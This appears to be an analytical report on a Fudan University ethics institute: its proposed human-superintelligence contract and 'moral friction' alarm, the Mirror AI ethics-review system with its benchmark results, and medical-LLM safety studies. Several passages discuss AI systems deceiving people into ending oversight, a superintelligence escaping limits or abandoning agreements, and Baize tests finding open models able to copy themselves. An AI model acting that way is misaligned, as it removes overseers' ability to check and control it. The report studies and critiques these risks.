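The idea has several sources. Thomas Hobbes thought people accept a common power out of fear of one another. Yang and colleagues call this a negative contract, and observe that a party which becomes strong enough may abandon it. They want a positive contract, which the parties keep because it improves their lives, and trace it to John Rawls. They take from T. M. Scanlon the idea that a moral relationship gives people standing to blame those who violate it. People would be able to blame the machine's owners, developers and operators as well as the machine,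 which is important because a company could otherwise shift the blame to its product. Yang and colleagues use Goethe's Faust, who sells his soul for extraordinary powers, as a warning against a bad bargain.

None of this concerns blockchain "smart contracts", programs that carry out a transaction automatically when a condition is met. The report criticises such programs for reducing human relations to inputs and outputs. CGAIG has added to the confusion by reposting its April announcement under the title *Fudan Think Tank Report, Smart Contract Ethics* (2026).

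### How the contract would work

The report turns the contract into a cycle with five stages:

1. The system monitors its interactions for signs of moral uncertainty.
2. It measures "moral friction" and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold that humans have set.
3. It isolates any duties that contradict each other and suspends the action.
4. A committee of philosophers, lawyers, AI scientists and members of the public makes a ruling.
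5. Engineers add the ruling to the system as a new rule.

The alarm uses a standard quantity from machine learning. A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text that might come next, and its "loss" is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that did come. The more the text surprises the model, the higher the loss. The system calculates this loss for the model in use and for a reference model, subtracts the second from the first, and adds up the gaps:

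moral friction = sum of (loss of current model − loss of reference model)

As initial guides to human preferences, the report suggests two public datasets, from Anthropic and Peking University, with about 330,000 comparisons between answers.

In an invented example, a home-care robot hears a greeting, then a cry for help from behind a neighbour's locked door, and then a recorded message in which the neighbour forbids anyone to enter. The threshold is 2.5.

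| What the robot hears | Current model's loss | Reference model's loss | Gap | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting | 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Cry for help | 3.7 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| "Nobody may enter" | 4.9 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 3.0 |

The total passes 2.5 at the third item and triggers the alarm. With natural logarithms, a total of 3.0 means the reference model assigned this sequence about 20 times the probability that the current model did.

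A second part of the system then checks the duties. The robot must enter to save a life, but it must stay out to protect the neighbour's privacy. In classical logic, any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so a machine that accepted both duties could derive nonsense. Four-valued logic avoids this by allowing a statement to be true, false, both or neither. The system marks the conflict "both", which prevents it from affecting the rest of the machine's reasoning.

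The system also tries to prove that the two duties are equivalent at a more abstract level, using a version of homotopy type theory, a branch of mathematical logic. In *Formalization of Dynamic Contract Ethics for Superintelligence* (2026), Qiu Dejun, one of the report's writers, and Li argue that the theory's demand for overall consistency makes it too rigid for an open, negotiable ethics. The July report adopts a "dynamic" variant but doesn't explain how it avoids this rigidity. If the proof fails, a small language model describes the conflict in plain words for the committee.

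### Does surprise measure moral conflict?

The alarm is the weakest part of the design. A model can predict a rare dialect or an unusual recipe poorly, though neither poses a moral problem. It might also easily predict every sentence of a dispute about a familiar moral dilemma such as abortion, because people have written so much about it.

Comparing two models helps somewhat, because text that is equally hard for both cancels out. The remaining difference between the models may come from their training data or their size. Yang's team calls its measure "epiplexity", a term from a 2026 paper by Marc Finzi and colleagues. But the definition the team quotes, the structured information that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data, does not concern values.

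Adding up the gaps can also set off the alarm in a harmless conversation, because the report's sample code has a default threshold of 0.5 and does not adjust for length. If the current model were worse than the reference by just 0.01 per word, the alarm would go off after about 50 words. The team could test the measure by asking people to mark moral conflicts in a set of conversations and checking whether the friction score finds them better than a word count does.

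The report sets targets of capturing more than 90% of moral conflicts and of making more than 95% of conflict descriptions clear enough for the committee to understand and rule on. Yang and colleagues present no trial of the system. They plan to track how often humans have to step in, but they set no target for false alarms, even though a system that flagged every sentence would capture 100% of conflicts. The timetable allows six months for preparation, a year for regional pilots and another eighteen months for worldwide expansion through UNESCO's networks, which is very fast for an untested system.

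The suspension is a problem even if the alarm works. The robot waits outside the locked door while the committee deliberates, which in effect puts privacy ahead of helping the person inside. Even the 72 hours that China's AI Measures allow for an emergency review would be too long for someone calling for help. The report doesn't cover what a machine should do when waiting is itself harmful. A workable version would need default rules for emergencies, with the committee reviewing them afterwards.

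### Ethicist AI

The committee handles individual conflicts. The report proposes Ethicist AI (伦理学家AI), a three-layer system, to supervise the contract as a whole and arbitrate when its terms are unclear or fail.

The value perception layer would map moral opinion without deciding who is right. It would use topological data analysis, a set of methods for finding the shape of data. Ratings of the wrongness of theft from people in many cultures might form one connected cluster, while ratings of abortion might form two. Ethicist AI would then leave room for both views of abortion in the contract. This is a reasonable way to find disagreement, but a cluster shows only that people hold a view. A survey in a slave-owning society might also have produced two clusters, and making room for both would have been wrong.

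The arbitration module looks for a Nash equilibrium, an arrangement that no party can improve for itself by changing only its own behaviour. In the report's example, one AI prioritises rescuing the young and another treats all lives as equal. The proposed settlement gives priority to the young in 80% of cases and to the old in 20%, and the people rescued first owe future services to the elderly. Yang and colleagues do not state what each side gains or loses under each option, so readers cannot check whether this split is an equilibrium. An equilibrium can also leave every party worse off than cooperation would, as in the prisoner's dilemma, where two suspects each act in their own interest.

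The self-correction loop tests the contract against extreme situations, such as the exhaustion of the world's resources. If the terms fail, Ethicist AI calls all the parties to a constitutional convention. It cannot rewrite the terms itself, and the report describes convening others as its highest power. This partly addresses the worry that an AI judge would become an AI ruler, although whoever decides when to hold a convention still has considerable influence.

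### Who has the last word?

Yang and colleagues promise that humans will keep the final decision. They also imagine a future population made up of people enhanced by AI, technical guardians of the contract, and people who refuse enhancement and live in "ecological reserves". At every revision of the contract, a reserve resident's vote would count the same as a superintelligence's.

The two promises are compatible only while humans outnumber the machines and the rules protect the committee. The committee makes the final decision in individual cases, but the convention can change the contract, presumably including the clause that gives the committee its power. Software can also copy itself, which Yang has listed among the dangers of superintelligence since 2025. The report does not explain whether each copy would have its own vote. It also does not say who appoints the committee, a question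 that belongs to the third of Wang Guoyu's levels of ethical governance, which the report repeats in its conclusion.

There is also no test for when an AI becomes a party to the contract. In the chapter on Gavalas, AI has no consciousness or moral agency, but later it votes. These may be two different stages of AI, but then someone has to decide when a system has passed from one to the other, and companies would have an interest in that decision.

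It is harder to explain why a far stronger party would keep the agreement. The report argues that unequal votes would turn the contract into a command. Commands depend on force, and a superintelligence would have no reason to obey humans, who would have much less of it. This explains why commanding a superintelligence would probably fail, but not why it would accept a vote that went against it. The report's objection to Hobbes, that the strong can leave, applies more strongly here than between states.

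Yang offers a more hopeful reason in his 2025 paper: humans and machines do not by nature harm each other, and both develop better together. Mutual benefit could sustain the contract for as long as a superintelligence needed something from people. After that, the contract would hold only if the superintelligence cared about people or about keeping its word, so it would depend on the alignment it was supposed to replace. Yang also suggests in the paper that humans may have no choice but to trust a superintelligence unconditionally, as Abraham trusted God. Such trust would make a contract with renegotiable clauses unnecessary.

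Yang's team acknowledges that the agreement could fail. In their conclusion, they imagine humanity signing a contract with a superintelligence and finding that every line is open to reinterpretation. They reply that a contract's value is that it can be revised. The philosopher Zhao Tingyang is less confident. Recommending Yang's 2026 book in CGAIG's *New Book Release丨Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), he warns that every response strategy has shortcomings and may not work.

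### Two alternatives

Bengio's "Scientist AI" would explain the world and estimate probabilities but have no goals of its own. It would avoid the problem of the stronger party, since there would be no other party to sign a contract with. Yang thinks this is too idealistic, and it does depend on developers giving up the agents that customers want. But the July report's glossary also calls Ethicist AI an "idealized pathway," and Bengio's proposal requires less of the machine because it doesn't depend on a superintelligence keeping promises.

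*Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm* (Sun and Wang, 2026), from Southeast University in Nanjing, makes a proposal closer to Yang's. It describes "reverse value alignment" (逆向价值对齐), in which people start adapting their values to AI. In the first stage, value deception, a system seems aligned and people stop checking. People then hand over their authority to judge, for example by learning to think and phrase questions in ways that suit the machine. In the last stage, "reverse colonisation", whatever a computer can calculate takes priority over whatever it cannot. The AI need not intend any of this. Like spherical risk, reverse value alignment concerns changes in people, but its stages give researchers something more definite to look for.

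Sun and Wang also want to treat humans and AI as equal subjects, but only at the level of ideas. In practice, they would build limits into AI: a working life that runs down over time, bounded abilities, caps on computing power and data, and checks on its social influence. A superintelligence might escape these limits, and companies have strong reasons not to impose them. Still, the limits would address the imbalance of power directly, before any contract exists.

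## How does the institute take part in ethics review, policy and public debate in China?

The institute's most practical contribution to ethics review is Mirror (一鉴), an AI system that reads a research application and reports where it seems to break the rules. The institute developed it with computer scientists and biologists at Fudan and with Zhongshan Hospital, a university affiliate. They launched version 1.0 on 26 July 2025 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai.

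Fudan University's *AI-Empowered Technology Ethics Review* (2025) gives workload as the reason, saying that the number of reviews in China had surged as ethics committees spread beyond medicine. Review offices elsewhere are also stretched. Morningstar, in *AI & IRB Administration*, describes a US university office where three full-time specialists and a half-time coordinator handle about 700 applications a year.

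### How Mirror checks a project

*Mirror* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which is built on Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-8B has 8 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. This is small for a language model, and a hospital can run Mirror on its own computers, so confidential applications don't have to leave the building. The team trained the model further on about 41,000 questions and answers about research ethics. They used another language model, ByteDance's Doubao, to write most of these from a collection of more than 22,000 books, papers, regulations and expert statements.

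Mirror keeps the rules in a separate store and updates them regularly, so it doesn't need retraining for each new regulation. The software splits each regulation into clauses, merges duplicates and writes every rule in four parts: a condition, a person or body, a word such as "must" or "may", and an action. It then arranges the rules as a graph that links people and institutions to the actions required of them, with a separate section for each type of research. Experts check the conditions because the software makes most of its mistakes there.

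Suppose a team is studying why a sleep disorder runs in families and plans to take saliva samples from parents and their adult children. Mirror classifies the project as biomedical research and identifies who has duties in it, such as the researchers and the hospital. It then collects every rule that applies to them in that type of research. One rule might be that if a study collects human samples, the researchers must tell participants how long the samples will be kept.

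Mirror searches the application for the twenty passages closest to this rule and keeps the best five. The model reads these and finds that the consent form promises confidentiality but gives no storage period. It marks the rule as violated, explains why, and cites the passage. The final report summarises the main risks, labels how serious they are, and lists the result for every rule. Mirror keeps rules that look unimportant because its developers consider it worse to miss a duty than to run an unnecessary check.

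This works for duties already written down. But the saliva samples could also reveal that a man is not his child's biological father, and there may be no rule about what the researchers should tell the family. For such problems, Mirror has another mode that imitates a committee meeting. Six AI agents play the members, including an ethicist, a doctor, a lawyer and a member of the public. They assess the project on ten points, such as consent, fairness and conflicts of interest, and then question an agent that plays the lead researcher. A secretary agent writes up whatever remains unresolved.

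### How well it works

The 2025 announcement said Mirror was more accurate than leading Chinese and foreign models but gave no figures. Ding and colleagues published some in February 2026. They don't say which version they tested, but its size and design match version 1.0.

Experts first marked the rule violations in 100 real research applications, with identifying details removed. The team then measured recall (the share of violations that a system finds) and precision (the share of its warnings that are correct). The F1 score combines the two and is high only if both are high.

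| System | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B alone | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4.1 alone | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-8B with Mirror's rules and search | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-V3 with Mirror's rules and search | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4.1 with Mirror's rules and search | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Mirror, with its specially trained model | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

At these rates, in a batch of applications with 100 violations, Mirror would find about 94 and raise about 29 false alarms. The rules and search raise Qwen3-8B's score from 0.15 to 0.58, and the ethics training raises it to 0.84.

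The result is impressive for such a small model, but most of the applications were fairly standard life-science studies. The test did not include DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons step by step and scored 83% to Mirror's 76% on the team's general ethics questions. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 are no longer leading models. The team also did not measure how many violations an ordinary committee would have found in the same applications, so Mirror could be better or worse than the people it is meant to help.

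The evidence for the committee mode is much weaker. Ethics experts wrote ten fictional applications, and Ding and colleagues describe two of them in detail. In one, a family study of a hereditary disease, Mirror's review mentioned the possibility of unexpected parentage and the other models' reviews did not. The paper describes the other models in one place as single reviewers and in another as using the same committee set-up, so readers can't tell whether the debate between agents made the difference.

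### Was it the world's first?

Researchers had been using AI in ethics review for some time before the launch of Mirror, which Fudan calls the world's first AI agent system designed for this purpose. *IRB-draft-generator* (Godwin, Bryant and colleagues, 2024) presented a tool that drafts applications to ethics committees. *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review* (Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025), published four weeks before Mirror's launch, tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o on Japanese research plans and consent forms.

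Grohmann (2025), in *EthicAlly*, cites two more precedents from 2024. Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan found that general-purpose chatbots could spot ethical problems in research proposals but missed some important ones. Porsdam Mann and colleagues proposed, but did not build, a model trained on a committee's past decisions and connected to the institution's policies, which is close to Mirror's design. Grohmann's system, EthicAlly, advises social scientists before they apply to a committee. It runs on an ordinary commercial model, and in a first test it found the intended problem in 24 of 25 fictional proposals.

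Fudan's claim is therefore plausible if it means the first working system with a model trained specifically for ethics review, but wrong if it means the first attempt to use AI for that purpose.

### Version 2.0 and the danger of relying on it

The institute and its partners released version 2.0 on 17 July 2026, at the same forum as Yang's latest report on superintelligence. Fudan University lists six areas for the new version: life sciences, biomedicine, medical devices, organ transplantation, ethics review for journals, and medical AI. The developers have calibrated the rules for only one of these, medical AI, and the other five are still in development. The rules for basic research, which version 1.0 already covered, are also calibrated. The main advance is therefore in medical AI, where the developers wanted to meet the requirements of the government's new AI Measures.

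Version 2.0 can also check whether an application is complete and answer questions during the review, and institutions can add their own rules. It is in use at Fudan's research office and at a national pilot base for medical AI led by Zhongshan Hospital. The announcement describes the system as "in operation" but also calls these uses pilots, and gives no test results for the new version.

Grohmann repeats a warning from Porsdam Mann and colleagues that committee members may think less carefully about a project if they believe an AI has already done the hard part. Zhao (2025), in *Ethicists flirt with AI to review human research*, reports similar fears of over-reliance. The article also reports supporters' argument that AI could catch errors and omissions and leave people more time for difficult questions.

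The developers reply that Mirror assists ethics committees and doesn't replace them. That leaves the decision with the committees but doesn't ensure that they review projects carefully. If Mirror misses 6 violations in 100, a reviewer who starts from its report has little reason to look for them. The danger is probably greatest in simplified reviews, where only two people examine a project.

Version 2.0 could increase this risk because its developers trained it on expert feedback to match reviewers' priorities and professional language. Wang's own group doubts that human feedback can fully align a model with human values. If the model learns the language of a good review faster than the judgement behind it, people may trust its reports more than they should.

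One remedy is for committee members to record their own view before they see Mirror's output. An interview about *Chat-IRB*, a proposal for a similar tool, describes a use that fits this order, in which the AI prompts a committee to reconsider or justify a decision that departs from the committee's earlier ones. Fudan could also measure the problem by planting known violations in applications and comparing what committees find with and without Mirror.

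### Advice to government

The institute also tries to influence the rules that Mirror applies. It says it released a handbook on the ethics of AI in medical imaging at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in 2023. The handbook explains the basic concepts and technology and gives practical guidance for different uses. The institute also wrote ethical guidelines for AI in medical research and clinical practice, which it says the Ministry of Science and Technology "formally accepted". Its recommendations on AI governance and the regulation of large language models appeared in *Reference for Policy Decision* (决策参考).

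This is the institute's own account, and "accepted" is vague. A ministry may accept a document because the work it commissioned is finished, or because it intends to put the contents into practice. The institute doesn't say which happened here, and it names no regulation that changed because of its advice on language models. Wang's advisory posts and the link with CAST give the institute access to officials, but access isn't evidence that officials adopted any particular recommendation.

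### Testing models against Chinese rules

The institute's researchers also test whether language models give advice that follows Chinese rules. For *Ethical Risks of Large Language Models in Medical Consultation* (2026), Xu, Ji and colleagues put 986 questions to eight models between July and September 2025. They based the questions on 168 articles from Chinese law and regulations on human reproduction. A typical question was a realistic request from a patient, a donor or a doctor that would break the rules in a way that wasn't obvious. An answer counted as risky if it was factually wrong, contradicted Chinese rules, encouraged something illegal or unsafe, or left out a necessary warning.

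On the 906 open-ended questions, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 gave risky answers 29.91% of the time. The figure was 16% for GPT-4 Turbo, 4.75% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 3.75% for the full-sized DeepSeek-R1. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models are not safe enough to advise patients on their own.

A separate AI model marked the answers, and on the two safety measures it was wrong about 10% and 12% of the time. These error rates are higher than the risk rates of the best models, so the test can't reliably rank those models, although the gap between 4% and 30% is probably real. The researchers also criticise all eight models for rarely citing the rules, but the full-sized DeepSeek-R1 did so in 736 of its 906 answers. They have better evidence for a lack of empathy, since even the most sympathetic model expressed concern for the user in only 291 answers.

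This study puts into practice the institute's aim of discussing ethics in Chinese terms. A patient in Shanghai needs advice that fits the law there, and a test based on universal principles might not check for that. But a model can follow every regulation without identifying one that is unjust, so the study's test covers only part of ethics. Some of the same researchers have extended the approach to medical ethics more widely. *A Human-Centric Pipeline for Aligning Large Language Models with Chinese Medical Ethics*, by Jin, Ying and colleagues, presents MedES, a benchmark that the institute's staff built with Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the technology company Ant Group.

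### Debates at its meetings

The programme of a 2025 forum on the ethics of the life sciences also listed a talk by Xu on how models handle Chinese reproductive ethics. The institute organised the forum with Fudan's School of Philosophy and Swissnex, Switzerland's science and innovation network. It has held two Sino-Swiss dialogues with Swissnex for early-career researchers, as well as a cross-cultural conference on AI ethics with scholars from the United States, Germany, Austria, Russia and elsewhere.

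Several talks at the Swiss forum were about medicine and consent. Yu Yang, from the institute, was to speak on how brain-computer interfaces may change a patient's personal identity. Cong Pang of Shanghai University was to discuss whether informed consent in precision medicine should move away from autonomy and towards trust.

Chinese scholars discussed the same problem at the Third China Forum on Ethics of Science and Technology, which the institute helped organise at Fudan on 21 and 22 November 2025. According to the CAST-FDU Institute of Technology Ethics for Human Future's *Closing Ceremony of the Third China Science and Technology Ethics Forum* (2025), Zhou Cheng of Peking University argued that ordinary consent is inadequate for brain implants. Patients may depend on an implant for years, and it may expose their neural data or disrupt their sense of self. Zhou proposed consent in several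 tiers, independent advisers for patients, and long-term follow-up.

Zhou wants to strengthen patients' autonomy, while Pang, judging by the topic, would rely on it less, but the two ideas may be compatible. Before surgery, patients can't know how living with an implant will affect their sense of self, so they need good information and doctors they can trust afterwards.

Speakers at the November forum also disagreed about whether people should adapt to AI as well as AI to people. Wang Shuqin of Capital Normal University argued that AI systems carry out human intentions, so humans remain responsible for aligning them with human values. She thought that because the law is slow to catch up, engineers also need moral self-discipline, and reviewers need to be fair and resist collusion. Zheng Qinghua, the Party chief of Tongji University, said alignment must be mutual, with developers adjusting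 AI through human feedback and people adapting to working with AI.

Zheng's proposal is reasonable if it means learning to use new tools well. But people who adapt too far could replace their own judgement with the machine's, which Sun and Wang call "reverse value alignment". Anyone who wants mutual alignment therefore needs to explain which human values should not change.

Wang Jinlin of Fudan raised the issue of AI's environmental impact, as energy use and emissions rise when AI becomes more capable. He proposed judging systems by "entropy efficiency", the social and economic value they produce for each unit of energy, and including energy use in ethical governance. This would favour useful applications over wasteful ones. But total emissions could still rise, since a more efficient technology may be used so widely that it consumes more energy overall.

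### Reviewing projects and testing models

In another talk in November, Yang Min, also of Fudan, presented the university's Baize platform for testing the safety of language models. The CAST-FDU Institute of Technology Ethics for Human Future reports that Yang Min's team tested 32 open models and found that 11 could copy themselves without human help. Yang Min saw this as a sign that models might escape human control. The finding does not show whether the models would copy themselves without being asked.

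An ethics committee relies largely on what a project's own team has written, so it could easily overlook such an ability. Mirror has the same limitation, because it can flag that an application lacks evidence of a model's safety but doesn't test the model. A review before training also comes too early to catch the undesigned abilities that Wang and her co-authors warned about in 2022. Safety tests, however, can't establish whether patients agreed to the use of their medical scans or whether a project is worth doing.

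The institute already has links to people who build and study large models. Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory supported the development of Mirror 1.0, and Wang lists the laboratory as one of her affiliations in the 2026 paper on the system. Ethics committees could also combine the two methods under the existing rules by asking for new safety tests at each follow-up check on an approved project. A committee could suspend the project if a model had gained a dangerous ability that was not in the original application.
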